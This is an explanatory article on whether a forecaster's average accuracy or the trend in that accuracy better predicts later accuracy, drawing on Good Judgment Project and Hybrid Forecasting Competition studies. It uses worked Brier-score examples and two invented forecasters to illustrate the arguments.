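# Past accuracy and past improvement as predictors of a forecaster's later accuracy

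## What accuracy level and accuracy trend mean

A forecaster's track record is the set of probabilities they gave for past events, together with the outcomes. In forecasting tournaments, many people give probabilities on the same questions about politics, economics or technology, and organisers use their track records to decide whose judgement to rely on next. Organisers could consider both the level and the trend of a forecaster's accuracy. Level is the forecaster's average accuracy over some past period, and trend is the direction and speed of change in that accuracy. Which of the two better predicts later accuracy matters to anyone assembling a panel to estimate when AI systems will reach a given capability. Many of the panel's questions will stay open for years, so the organiser has to choose people based on their records on other questions.

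Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Daniel, have each answered a hundred questions a year for three years. Ruth beat most of her peers every year by about the same margin. Daniel began badly, reached the middle of the field in his second year and narrowly beat Ruth in his third. An organiser with one place to fill for next year would choose Ruth based on average accuracy, but Daniel if they expected his improvement to continue. To justify either choice, the organiser needs a measure of accuracy that is comparable across years.

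### Scoring a forecast

The usual starting point is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose Ruth gives an 80% probability that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it collapses, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. All worked examples here use this scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Another version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, uses the 0-to-2 scale, on which a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

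Most tournament questions stay open for weeks or months, and forecasters may change their minds during that time. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore score a forecaster's latest estimate on each day a question was open, then average the daily scores. For the days before a forecaster's first estimate, they use the median score of the other participants. A forecaster who updates promptly when the news changes thus gains an advantage over one who was equally accurate at first but stopped updating.

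### From raw scores to relative accuracy

Raw Brier scores do not compare across different questions. Daniel could halve his average from one year to the next simply by moving to easier questions, or by answering the same sort of question closer to its deadline, when much of the uncertainty has gone. The common remedy is to standardise within each question, that is, to compare a forecaster only with the other people who answered it. Karvetski and colleagues use this formula:

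relative accuracy = (average score on the question − forecaster's score) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the question

The subtraction runs in that order so that a higher number means better accuracy. Say that on a hard question the average Brier score is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.10 and Daniel scores 0.20. His relative accuracy is +1: he beat the field by one standard deviation. On an easy question the average is 0.05, the standard deviation 0.03, and he scores 0.08. His raw score is much lower than before, yet his relative accuracy is −1. Averaging such values over all the questions he answered in a season gives his relative accuracy for the season. (Atanasov and Himmelstein subtract the other way round, so in their tables a negative number is the good one.)

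Standardising has the drawback of giving every question equal weight. A question on which nearly everybody said 95%, and nearly everybody was right, reveals little about who is skilled, but it counts as much as one that clearly separated stronger from weaker forecasters. Item response models, which come from educational testing, address this by estimating each person's skill together with how hard each question is and how sharply it separates forecasters by skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a very easy maths problem, which cannot distinguish a middling student from a brilliant one, since both will solve it, but may be quite good at distinguishing between two weak students. Under these models, a forecaster's estimated skill depends mostly on the questions that carry information about skill.

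*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) fitted a version of the model to a geopolitical tournament, also accounting for how each question gets easier as its resolution date approaches. This version gives each person a single skill value for the whole period, so it is a more refined measure of level but cannot show a trend.

### Level, trend and recent form

We can now use relative accuracy to summarize the two invented records. Level is the simple average of relative accuracy over the three years. Trend is the slope of a straight line fitted to the three yearly values, in units of relative accuracy per year. A third summary, recent form, is an average that gives more weight to the latest periods.

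| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Year 2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Year 3 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Level (plain average) | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Recent form (weights 1, 2, 3) | +0.5 | +0.27 |
| Trend (slope per year) | 0 | +0.5 |
| Year 4 if the trend continues | +0.5 | +1.1 |

People who say that they prefer "someone on the way up" often mean that they prefer recent form, which can give a different prediction from a trend. A weighted average of past years can never exceed the best of those years, so recent form cannot put Daniel above +0.6, his best year, however heavily it weights year three. Extending his slope puts him at +1.1. Recent form does not always favour him either. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 he still trails Ruth, and he passes her only if the organiser ignores nearly everything before the last year. Preferring recent form assumes that older results have become less informative,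 whereas relying on the trend assumes that whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind using AI systems' benchmark scores. It tests a historical mean (level) against a rule that repeats the latest value (the extreme case of recent form). Repeating the latest value cut the average error by roughly a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data, and on the monthly data every time-series model tested did better still. The result shows how badly a plain average can do, but it transfers poorly to human forecasters. Benchmark scores are raw scores in a field where successive systems have improved steeply, so an old average is too low for nearly all of them. Standardised scores for people don't have this shared upward trend.

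"The forecasters improved" can mean that the group as a whole became more accurate or that some members improved relative to the others. If everyone in a tournament halves their Brier score between one year and the next, the group has a strong upward trend in accuracy, but nobody's relative accuracy need change. Detecting a group trend requires a benchmark outside the group. *Learning to forecast* (2022), an analysis of a forecasting course, computes the share of participants who beat a fixed benchmark method each week, on the reasoning that the share should rise if people learn as they go. The paper's conjecture is that such learning was limited. Because this share describes the whole class, it cannot be used to decide which member to hire.

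A forecaster's own trend is what remains after the trend shared by all forecasters is removed, and it can be misleading. Someone who improves at the same pace as everyone else has a trend of zero, and someone whose skill stays the same while others improve has a negative trend. The trend also depends on who is in the pool. If the weakest tenth of participants drop out after year one, the pool's average accuracy rises, and a forecaster with unchanged skill appears to get worse. FutureSearch, which enters a forecasting bot in tournaments, describes the same problem with comparing seasons, since the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots all change in between. Relative scores largely correct for changes in the news and the questions, but not for changes in the rivals.

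### Persistence and how to measure it

A feature of a forecaster's past record, such as accuracy level or trend, persists to the degree that it predicts the forecaster's accuracy relative to others on later questions. Studies measure this persistence in several ways, nearly always for level rather than trend, and their figures vary a good deal with the method.

The most direct measure of persistence is the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next, where 1 would mean that they kept their relative standing exactly and 0 that the first season was no guide to the second. For the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a US intelligence-sponsored tournament of 2011 to 2015, Karvetski and colleagues report correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three pairs of adjacent seasons. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite 0.37 and 0.44 for end-of-season leaderboard ranks in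 the same project. Interpreting these figures requires knowing who was in the sample and how accuracy was scored, and both differ between the two sources. Karvetski and colleagues kept only people with at least five scored questions in the earlier season and five forecasts with written reasons in the later one. They also multiplied each person's relative accuracy by the share of the season's questions that person answered, so a stable habit of answering many questions may account for part of the correlation.

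Split halves are an alternative when there is only one season. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly divided each forecaster's questions into two sets and correlated accuracy on one with accuracy on the other. For 515 Good Judgment forecasters, the correlation was 0.74. A high correlation shows that the measure is reliable, meaning that it reflects real differences between people more than luck. Those differences may still not last, because random halves mix early and late questions. Questions from Daniel's bad first year would fall into both halves, and he would look like a consistent forecaster with a level of about +0.1.

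Splitting by date avoids that. Himmelstein and colleagues compared the accuracy of 326 volunteers on the first 94 questions to resolve in a 2018 tournament with their accuracy on the remaining 94. The correlation was 0.36 with simple standardised scores, 0.40 with a statistical model that adjusts for timing, and 0.36 with the item response model. These volunteers answered only about 14 questions each on average, far fewer than the Good Judgment sample, and having fewer answers per person lowers any correlation, so the drop from 0.74 can't be attributed to time alone.

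The third measure is the share of top performers who stay on top. According to the research group AI Impacts, roughly 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, kept that status from one year to the next. If rank were pure luck, about 2% of them would have done so. The measure is coarse because it counts a forecaster who slips just below the cut-off the same as one who falls far below it. It also leaves out the other 98% of the field, where most candidates for a panel will come from.

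### Regression toward the mean

Even where level persists and nobody's skill changes, the best forecasters of one season will on average do less well in the next, and the worst will do better. A season's score is part skill and part luck. Those at the very top tend to have had both, and the luck does not carry over. The effect's size depends on the correlation between seasons. If scores in two seasons have the same spread and correlate at 0.4, someone who finished two standard deviations above the average should expect to finish 0.8 standard deviations above it next time, and someone who finished two below should expect to finish 0.8 below.

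This matters more for Daniel than for Ruth. Bad luck followed by ordinary luck also produces a poor start and a recovery, so any organiser who searches a large pool for people who "started low and improved" will find plenty. Regression toward the mean would account for a move from −0.4 to somewhere near zero, but Daniel's third year at +0.6 needs another explanation. He may have improved, had a lucky year, or been a good forecaster all along with a first year unlucky enough to hide it, and we can't tell which from three yearly scores.

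### The test that would settle the question

What could settle it is a study of many forecasters that uses past level and past trend side by side to predict relative accuracy on new questions:

later relative accuracy = *a* + *b* × level + *c* × trend

Here *b* is the effect of level among people with the same trend, and *c* is the effect of trend among people with the same level. If *c* is close to zero, an organiser can ignore Daniel's slope. A positive *c* is harder to interpret, because level and trend are calculated from the same seasons. With three past seasons, the equation gives the first a weight of *b*/3 − *c*/2, the second *b*/3 and the third *b*/3 + *c*/2. If *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which are those of the recent-form average in the table, scaled down. With *b* still at 0.6, the first season's weight turns negative only when *c* exceeds 0.4.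 A bad start then counts in a forecaster's favour, which is what someone who bets on improvement is assuming. Daniel's predicted score overtakes Ruth's only once *c* passes 0.48, when the first season's weight is already negative.

So a significant coefficient on trend would not be enough to justify picking him. The study would have to show that level and trend together predict better than recent form does, using forecasters or seasons that were not used to estimate *b* and *c*. It would also have to account for people who quit, since only those who continue have later scores, and improving forecasters may be more likely to continue.

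Literature searches found no study of human forecasters that runs this test. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review collects more than 40 measures for spotting skilled forecasters, including past Brier scores, intelligence tests and update size, but not a forecaster's past slope. Karvetski and colleagues compare prior-season accuracy with update size, the number of forecasts per question and several measures of the written reasoning, but they also leave out slope. The data for the test may well exist, because some Good Judgment forecasters took part in all four seasons. That is enough to fit a slope to the first three seasons and check it against the fourth.

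## The view that accuracy level persists

The simplest way to fill a panel is to rank candidates by their average relative accuracy and take them from the top. The argument for this is that forecasting skill depends on things that change slowly in adults, such as reasoning ability, political knowledge and the habit of revising an estimate when the news changes. Luck varies from question to question and most of it cancels out over a long record, so a long average comes close to measuring skill, which should be much the same next year. In its summary of evidence from the Good Judgment Project, AI Impacts puts past performance in the same broad domain first among the things associated with accurate forecasting, ahead of intelligence, domain expertise and training.

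An organiser who accepts this argument takes Ruth. Daniel's good third year counts in his favour, but only as a third of his record.

### Persistence in the Good Judgment Project

The project's headline figure is a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. AI Impacts and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) both take this figure from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, along with the figure of roughly 70% for superforecasters who kept their status. Neither summary gives the sample or scoring rule behind the correlation, so the project's journal papers are a better source of evidence.

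*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people through the first two years of the tournament. They made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, and the average participant tried 121 of them. With scores standardised within each question, Cronbach's alpha was 0.88. This statistic approaches 1 when the same people tend to do well across the items on a test. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so 0.88 over 199 questions corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.04 between scores on any two of them. Scores on a couple of hundred questions together are therefore strong evidence of who is skilled, even though a score on any one question is very weak evidence.

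The same researchers also tested whether a short early record could identify good forecasters. Once 25 questions had closed and participants had tried 15 on average, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and tracked both groups on the remaining 174 questions. The groups stayed an average of 0.54 apart in relative accuracy for the rest of the two years, whereas they would have scored alike if the early ranking had been luck. That gap was nearly twice the standard deviation of the participants' overall averages, which was 0.29. People who did well on one format, region or length of question also tended to do well on the others.

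Past accuracy also predicts later accuracy better than other measures do. In the Good Judgment data that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, past accuracy correlated at about 0.75 with accuracy on new questions. The best behavioural predictor, the size of the changes forecasters made to their estimates, correlated at 0.45. Across all the studies in the review, the median correlation for measures that did not use accuracy was 0.20.

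How well accuracy level persists also depends on how forecasters are scored. Some Good Judgment participants traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the project ranked them by their profits. Atanasov and Himmelstein give correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 between those ranks in adjacent seasons, about half the correlations they give for ranks by Brier score. An organiser who has only trading profits should expect past level to be a much weaker guide.

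The results from Mellers and colleagues call for caution for two reasons. The study included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, so the findings provide little evidence about anyone who lost interest. Some of the persistence also came from the forecasters' surroundings. The project had randomly assigned participants to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probabilistic reasoning, and they kept the same arrangement in the second year if it was still running. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with being on a team and 0.17 with training. Squaring these correlations gives 9% and 3% of the variation between forecasters, which is too little to explain the whole pattern. But a forecaster who did well in both years partly because of helpful teammates would lose their help on a new panel.

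### Superforecasters and regression toward the mean

The project's boldest claim for persistence concerns its top forecasters, whom it selected each year and placed in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by the same research group, reports that these forecasters defied regression toward the mean two years in a row and stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions. AI Impacts more cautiously describes "some regression to the mean", since about 30% lost their top status from one year to the next.

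Even so, 70% is surprisingly high. If scores follow a bell curve in both years and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of those in the top 2% one year would be there again the next. A rate of 70% would require a correlation of about 0.95, which is higher than any estimate for forecasters in general. Two possible explanations are that the project held existing superforecasters to a less strict standard than newcomers, and that the elite teams made their members more accurate.

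In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of the teams. To be invited after the first year, a forecaster had to have answered at least 45 questions and finished in the top 2% of their experimental condition. People who only just qualified had almost the same measured accuracy as people who only just missed out, so chance largely decided which of them were invited. Comparing the two groups in the second year, a method known as regression discontinuity, is therefore close to a randomised experiment. The researchers counted everyone who was invited, including those who declined, because the people who accepted may have been keener.

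An invitation raised second-year relative accuracy by 0.265 (standard error 0.035), which is large enough to explain why superforecasters did not appear to regress toward the mean. Members of the top 2% start about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, they should fall to about 1.6, a drop of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is 0.29, as in the sample that Mellers and colleagues studied, that drop is about 0.25 in relative accuracy, slightly less than the gain from the invitation. The match is partly coincidence, because the samples differ and the 0.265 applies to people near the cut-off, whereas the very best may have gained more or less. Still, the calculation shows that superforecasters could have regressed as expected without appearing to.

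The comparison may be biased because Horowitz and colleagues included only people who answered at least 30 questions in the second year, and being invited to an elite team may have affected who kept answering. The design also can't separate the effects of training, status and good colleagues, which all came with being on an elite team. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, a summary of the project's research, notes that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates.

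The original paper acknowledges much of this, describing superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". An organiser can use a track record to identify only the part that was discovered, so the superforecasters' continued success is weak evidence that past accuracy level alone predicts later accuracy. The results for the other 743 forecasters are better evidence, because Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis and got the same results when they included them.

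### Predicting later questions from earlier ones

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the same US intelligence agency launched in 2017, gives a cleaner test of how a forecaster's record becomes more predictive as it grows. Organisers randomly assigned participants to research groups at the start of each season, so no group could build a roster of proven forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues analysed two seasons. The first ran from March to November 2018 and had 188 questions. The 326 volunteers mentioned earlier took part in this season, and each made at least five forecasts.

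The three estimates of each volunteer's skill all start from a transformed Brier score, on which higher is better and a few very bad forecasts do not dominate the result. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores zero.

The simplest estimate averages these scores after standardising them within each question, which corrects for the question's difficulty but not for how close to the deadline each forecast was. The hierarchical estimate also corrects for timing by treating each forecast's accuracy as the sum of the forecaster's average, the question's average, an effect of the time remaining and a random error. The item response estimate also lets questions differ in how quickly they get easier as the deadline approaches and in how sharply they separate forecasters by skill.

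To test the estimates, Himmelstein and colleagues ordered the questions by when they resolved and calculated everyone's skill after the first 10, then after 20, and so on up to 80. At each step they predicted accuracy on questions 81 to 188 for the 216 forecasters with enough data. A tournament organiser faces much the same problem when some questions have resolved and they must decide whom to trust on the rest. The researchers repeated the test in 2019 with a longer series of questions.

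| Skill estimate | What it adjusts for | Variance explained in 2018, after 80 questions | Variance explained in 2019, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Difficulty | 34% | 41% |
| Hierarchical | Difficulty and timing | 41% | 48% |
| Item response | Difficulty, timing and how well each question separates forecasters | 57% | 53% |

These percentages refer to the variance between forecasters, meaning the lasting differences in how accurate people were on the later questions. Individual forecasts vary far more than that, and the models explain much less of that variation. The models also included the number of forecasts and questions each person had attempted, their scores on intelligence and knowledge tests, and their age, gender and education, so past accuracy alone did not explain 57%. Past accuracy clearly helped, though. In a separate analysis of the full 2018 season,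 the tests and personal details explained 14% without past performance.

The researchers then measured each kind of predictor's contribution by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the gain. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance contributed more than test scores or personal details. But "past performance" included activity as well as accuracy, and until about 40 questions had resolved, the best single predictor was the total number of forecasts a person had made. Since the model also included how many different questions they had tried, this result partly reflects how often they revised their forecasts.

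It makes sense that activity predicted later accuracy better than past scores did early on. Volunteers answered an average of only 14 of the 188 questions, about one in thirteen, so many would have had only one or two scores when 20 questions had resolved. A skill estimate from so few scores mostly reflects luck, whereas the number of forecasts is known exactly and reflects a habit that tends to go with accuracy. On a criterion that penalises extra predictors, adding the performance data did not clearly improve the model until 60 questions had resolved. An organiser with only a short record might therefore learn more from how diligently someone forecasts than from their average score.

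The item response model's advantage also shrank in a harder test, in which the researchers estimated skill on the first 60 questions, fitted their prediction model on the next 64 and checked it on the last 64. The item response and hierarchical estimates did about equally well, and both beat the simple average. Correcting for timing seems to matter more than the added complexity of item response modelling, which could take an hour or more to run, while the hierarchical model took seconds.

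In the 2019 season, Himmelstein and colleagues tested whether the results would hold for a very different group, 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. On average they answered about 55 of the season's 398 questions, nearly four times as many as the volunteers had. Skill estimates from the first half of the questions predicted performance on the second half better than in 2018. Atanasov and Himmelstein give a correlation of 0.54, up from 0.36.

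In this season, estimated skill was a better predictor than the activity measures from the start, probably because the pay rules left little variation in how much people forecast. But the models improved more slowly. After 80 questions, the item response version explained 35% of the variance between forecasters, compared with 57% for the volunteers at the same point. The researchers attributed this to having fewer forecasts per question at each stage, because more questions were open at once.

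Giving more weight to people with higher predicted skill improved the combined forecast in both seasons, but in the 2018 season the gains over an unweighted average were small, between 0.09 and 0.16 standard deviations. The choice of skill estimate mattered even less, and in the 2019 season Himmelstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods that used past accuracy. An organiser can therefore get most of the benefit from a rough estimate of who is good.

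Both seasons lasted less than a year, so these results show that accuracy level persists over a few months. The Good Judgment data are still the main source on whether it persists from one year to the next.

### A season's average and a single forecast

Karvetski and colleagues found a season-to-season correlation of about 0.70 in forecasters' accuracy, but in the same data past accuracy correlated only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Past accuracy was their best predictor of a person's accuracy over a season, but a score for the quality of the written reasoning was a better predictor for individual forecasts. A person's past accuracy is the same number for every forecast they make, so it can't be used to distinguish their careful forecasts from their careless ones.

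Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.13 comes from luck. The researchers score each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from that of the local crowd median, which is the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, Ruth says 80% and the crowd median is 70%. If the event happens, Ruth scores 0.04 and the crowd 0.09, so she gains 0.05. If it doesn't, she scores 0.64 and the crowd 0.49, so she loses 0.15. On average she gains 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of her results is 0.08. She will look worse than the crowd on one question in five, even though her probabilities are always correct.

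Over a season the luck averages out. In the simplest model, where every score is lasting skill plus independent luck, the correlation grows with the number of questions *n*:

correlation over *n* questions = correlation for one forecast × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*))

Here *s* is the share of the variation in single scores that reflects lasting differences between forecasters. The alpha of 0.88 in the study by Mellers and colleagues implies that *s* is about 0.036. Averaging would then raise the correlation from 0.13 for a single question to about 0.45 over 20 questions and 0.55 over 50. It would not rise above about 0.69 however many questions were averaged.

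So averaging explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The calculation is rough, because the single-forecast measure is not standardised and is probably more affected by luck than the scores used to calculate the alpha. With *s* at 0.02, 50 questions would give 0.65. For the single-forecast measure, Karvetski and colleagues also used only the first forecast that a person explained in writing on each question, whereas the season measure gives credit for later updates too. If the habit of updating lasts from year to year, it will raise the season correlation but not the single-forecast one.

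The season measure's adjustment for participation could raise the correlation further, because it shrinks some people's scores far more than others'. Multiplying a person's average by the share of questions they answered in effect gives them an average score of zero on every question they skipped. Mellers and colleagues left out scores of this kind because they would have reduced the differences between individuals, but smaller differences don't necessarily weaken a correlation.

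In a hypothetical season of 100 questions, half the forecasters answer all of them and half answer only 10. If skill doesn't change between seasons and has a standard deviation of 0.3, and luck on a single question has a variance of 0.9, the correlation between seasons is 0.91 for those who answer every question, 0.50 for those who answer 10, and 0.65 for everyone together. The adjustment raises the overall correlation to 0.90 without anyone becoming more consistent, because it pulls the scores of those who answer 10 questions so close to zero that the other forecasters determine the result.

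It makes sense to discount an average over 10 questions, but the adjusted correlation then mostly describes people who answer a lot of questions. The adjustment can also make a habit of answering more questions look like skill. Two forecasters who both average +0.3 on the questions they answer are equally accurate, but if one answers 90% of the questions and the other 30%, their adjusted scores are +0.27 and +0.09. If they keep the same habits next season, the gap will reappear and count as persistence in accuracy.

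The published figures don't allow an exact estimate of how much the adjustment adds to the 0.70. High correlations are possible without it, since the same project's correlation of about 0.75 between random sets of questions came from plain averages. But the project's leaderboard also gave people the average score on questions they skipped, and its ranks correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44 between seasons. Ranks may understate persistence, because a small change in score can move someone many places in the crowded middle of a leaderboard.

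The 0.70 figure is probably a fair guide for people who forecast on most of the questions in a season. For a candidate with few scored forecasts, the 0.36 among the 2018 volunteers is a safer expectation. Accuracy level persists in both cases, but how clearly it shows depends largely on the number of scored forecasts.

None of these studies compares level with trend. Himmelstein and colleagues updated their skill estimates every 10 or 20 questions, but each estimate pooled all the results up to that point, so a forecaster who was improving and one who was getting worse could receive the same value. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters stayed apart as groups, but that result doesn't show which forecasters within each group were rising or falling. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves 58% of the variance in next year's accuracy unexplained. Luck must account for a good part of that, but some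 forecasters may also have been improving in a way that their averages concealed.

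## The view that improvement predicts later accuracy

If averages can hide improvement, an organiser who ranks candidates by average accuracy will undervalue those who are getting better. Forecasting is partly a learned skill. People can learn to start with base rates (how often events of a given kind happen), revise their estimates when the news changes, and compare their confidence with their results. On this view, a forecaster's early scores show how accurate they were before they learned these habits, and rising accuracy is a sign that they are learning them, so an organiser who accepts the argument would choose Daniel.

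A forecaster's past rate of improvement is useful only if people who improved a lot in the past tend to keep improving, so evidence that forecasters improve is not enough to justify choosing one on that basis. Most of the evidence for this view concerns improvement of some kind, but very little of it concerns whether large past gains tend to continue.

### Commitment to self-improvement

The best-known claim comes from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. They name "perpetual beta", a term for software that its makers keep revising, as the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster. They define it as "the degree to which one is committed to belief updating and self-improvement" and rate it roughly three times as powerful as intelligence, the next best predictor. Econlib, an economics website, quotes the passage in its 2015 review of the book.

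It is unclear how they measured this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the project's evidence for AI Impacts in 2019, could find no source or data for the claim and no working definition of perpetual beta. The phrase "three times as powerful" is also ambiguous. Perpetual beta accounts for nine times as much of the variation between forecasters as intelligence does if the phrase compares correlations, but only three times as much if it compares shares of variation.

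The closest published measure is in the study by Mellers and colleagues. They started from the psychologist Carol Dweck's idea of a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop an ability through work, and presumed that the more accurate forecasters would have it. They inferred motivation from how many questions people tried, how often they updated their forecasts and how long they looked at a question before answering. These behaviours measure effort, and someone could score highly on all of them for four years without improving relative to other forecasters.

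*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the same project, casts some doubt on the claim. It measured "grit", or perseverance towards long-term goals, in the first three years of the tournament. Grittier forecasters were no more accurate in any of those years, and were slightly less accurate in the first. Cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four years. Grit is not the same as perpetual beta, and the analysis left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer in the year, which excluded the least persistent people. But if a commitment to improving were three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence, a related trait should have shown at least some benefit.

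In the same paper's models for years one and two, the coefficient for updating, measured by forecasts per question, was about three times the one for cognitive ability (0.08 and 0.07, against 0.03 and 0.02). In years three and four, cognitive ability had the larger coefficient, at 0.02 and 0.03, against 0.01 for forecasts per question. The comparison is rough, because the ability measure adds up three test scores and may not be on the same scale. The match with the book's figure may also be a coincidence. If the figure did come from a comparison like this one, the results from the later years don't support it.

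Even a well-measured version of the claim would link a personal quality, not past improvement, to high accuracy later. Ruth could be the more committed of our two forecasters. She may go over every mistake and learn as fast as her rivals do, which would keep her relative accuracy at +0.5. Daniel may have improved because he changed jobs and had more time to read the news. An organiser who wants committed people would do better to look at how candidates work than to infer commitment from their scores.

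### Improvement between the first forecast and the last

Updating is the part of perpetual beta that researchers can count. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the four years of the Good Judgment tournament, in which participants made over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Its main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and changed their estimates on at least ten questions. The researchers calculated how often each person updated, how large the changes were and how often the person re-entered the same estimate. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes.

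The paper's summary also describes the frequent updaters as having "improved over time", but this improvement runs from a person's first forecast on a question to their last on the same question, so it doesn't directly support trend. People who updated more often had no advantage at the first forecast. By the last, each standard deviation of extra updating went with a gain of 0.18 in relative accuracy, part of which reflects later information. People who made small changes did so because their first estimates were already good. Their advantage for each standard deviation was 0.12 at the first forecast and only 0.04 at the last.

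A forecaster could improve in this way on every question and still be no better in the third year than in the first. Because forecasts are scored daily, the habit of updating raises a person's level. Ruth's steady +0.5 might come entirely from the later weeks of each question, when her rivals have stopped paying attention. Atanasov and colleagues also pooled the seasons without separating people who took part once from those who came back, so their results can't show who improved from one year to the next.

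Frequent updating and small changes on a random half of each person's questions both predicted better accuracy on the other half. Together with the rate of re-entered estimates and whether a person had received training, these measures explained 28% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Adding accuracy on the same half as the updating measures raised this to 57%. In that model, a one-standard-deviation difference in this accuracy was associated with a difference of 0.173 in relative accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.037 for update frequency and 0.024 for update size. Updating therefore adds some information about a forecaster beyond their average accuracy, but much less than the average provides. Because the halves were random, this tested whether updating predicts accuracy on other questions, not on later ones.

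Update frequency also predicts accuracy less well among very good forecasters. The 175 superforecasters in the data made about five forecasts per question, compared with two in the main sample, and among them update frequency had no significant relationship with accuracy. An organiser choosing between people who all update often will learn little from counting their updates.

Updating habits might still help in judging whether a rise in accuracy is real. Forecasters' update frequency on one half of their questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequency on the other half, so a few dozen questions are enough to measure it well. If Daniel went from one forecast per question in his first year to three in his third, an organiser could clearly see the change and would have a reason other than luck for his better scores. Atanasov and colleagues did not test whether changes in updating precede changes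 in accuracy, so this is only a plausible use of their findings.

Making forecasters update in smaller steps would probably not help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if they had made smaller changes, accuracy worsened by up to 4%. Most people would have been slightly more accurate with larger changes. A forecaster who starts updating in small steps after hearing that experts do so may look more skilled without becoming more skilled.

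### Training and experience

Chang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people can improve, because the project randomly assigned forecasters to training. The training took less than an hour and taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common biases. From the third year, it also covered political reasoning, such as identifying the most powerful players and what they want.

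In the first year, a course on probability lowered Brier scores by 10% relative to the untrained group, and a course on building scenarios lowered them by 11%. A combined course lowered them by 12% in the second year, and revised versions lowered them by 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. (The paper's text swaps the two groups' results for the fourth year, but the trained group is ahead in its summary table and regressions.) The gap in relative accuracy between trained and untrained forecasters was between 0.07 and 0.15 each year.

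These gains don't show that improvement continues. A forecaster with a relative accuracy of 0 might take the course between two seasons and score +0.15 in the second, a gain equal to the largest gap in the study. A slope fitted to those two seasons would predict +0.30 for the third, while the simplest version of recent form, which repeats the latest score, would predict +0.15. Which prediction is better depends on whether training leads to continued improvement or a single jump.

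The best available evidence on this comes from returning forecasters. From the second year on, Chang and colleagues could compare veterans with newcomers answering the same questions under the same conditions. The table gives their results with the signs reversed, so higher numbers are better.

| | Newcomers | Veterans | Veterans' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2, untrained | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
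| Year 2, trained | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Year 3, untrained | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Year 3, trained | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

Forecasters who had taken part before did not differ significantly in accuracy from newcomers in any year. In the second year, the untrained veterans and newcomers had the same average Brier score, 0.39 on the 0-to-2 scale. In the third year, the untrained veterans scored worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33. The trained veterans had taken the course more than once by then but were no better than people who had just taken it for the first time. For the fourth year, the paper gives separate results only for newcomers. Subtracting them from that year's totals leaves 26 veterans, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

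A result that is not significant doesn't rule out a real effect, but these figures limit how large the effect is likely to be. The average of the four differences, weighted by precision, is −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to +0.03. This calculation treats the four comparisons as independent, though some veterans appear in both years. Even so, a year or two of experience probably improved the average forecaster's relative accuracy less than an hour of training did.

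The comparison could be biased against the veterans. Promotion to the elite teams removed the best of them, although losing so few people would lower the group's average by only about 0.01. Some of the third-year newcomers may also have had two years of practice elsewhere, because the project took in forecasters from rival teams that year. On the other hand, the veterans had chosen to return and were probably keener than the average newcomer, which should have made experience look more valuable than it is.

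These figures also compare groups, and a group average can hide large differences in how individuals changed. If half the untrained veterans had gained 0.2 since their first year and the other half had lost 0.2, the average would not have moved. Comparing veterans with newcomers can't show whether the half that gained went on gaining. It does rule out the simplest argument for using past improvement as a predictor, which is that nearly everyone who keeps forecasting keeps improving beyond a beginner's level.

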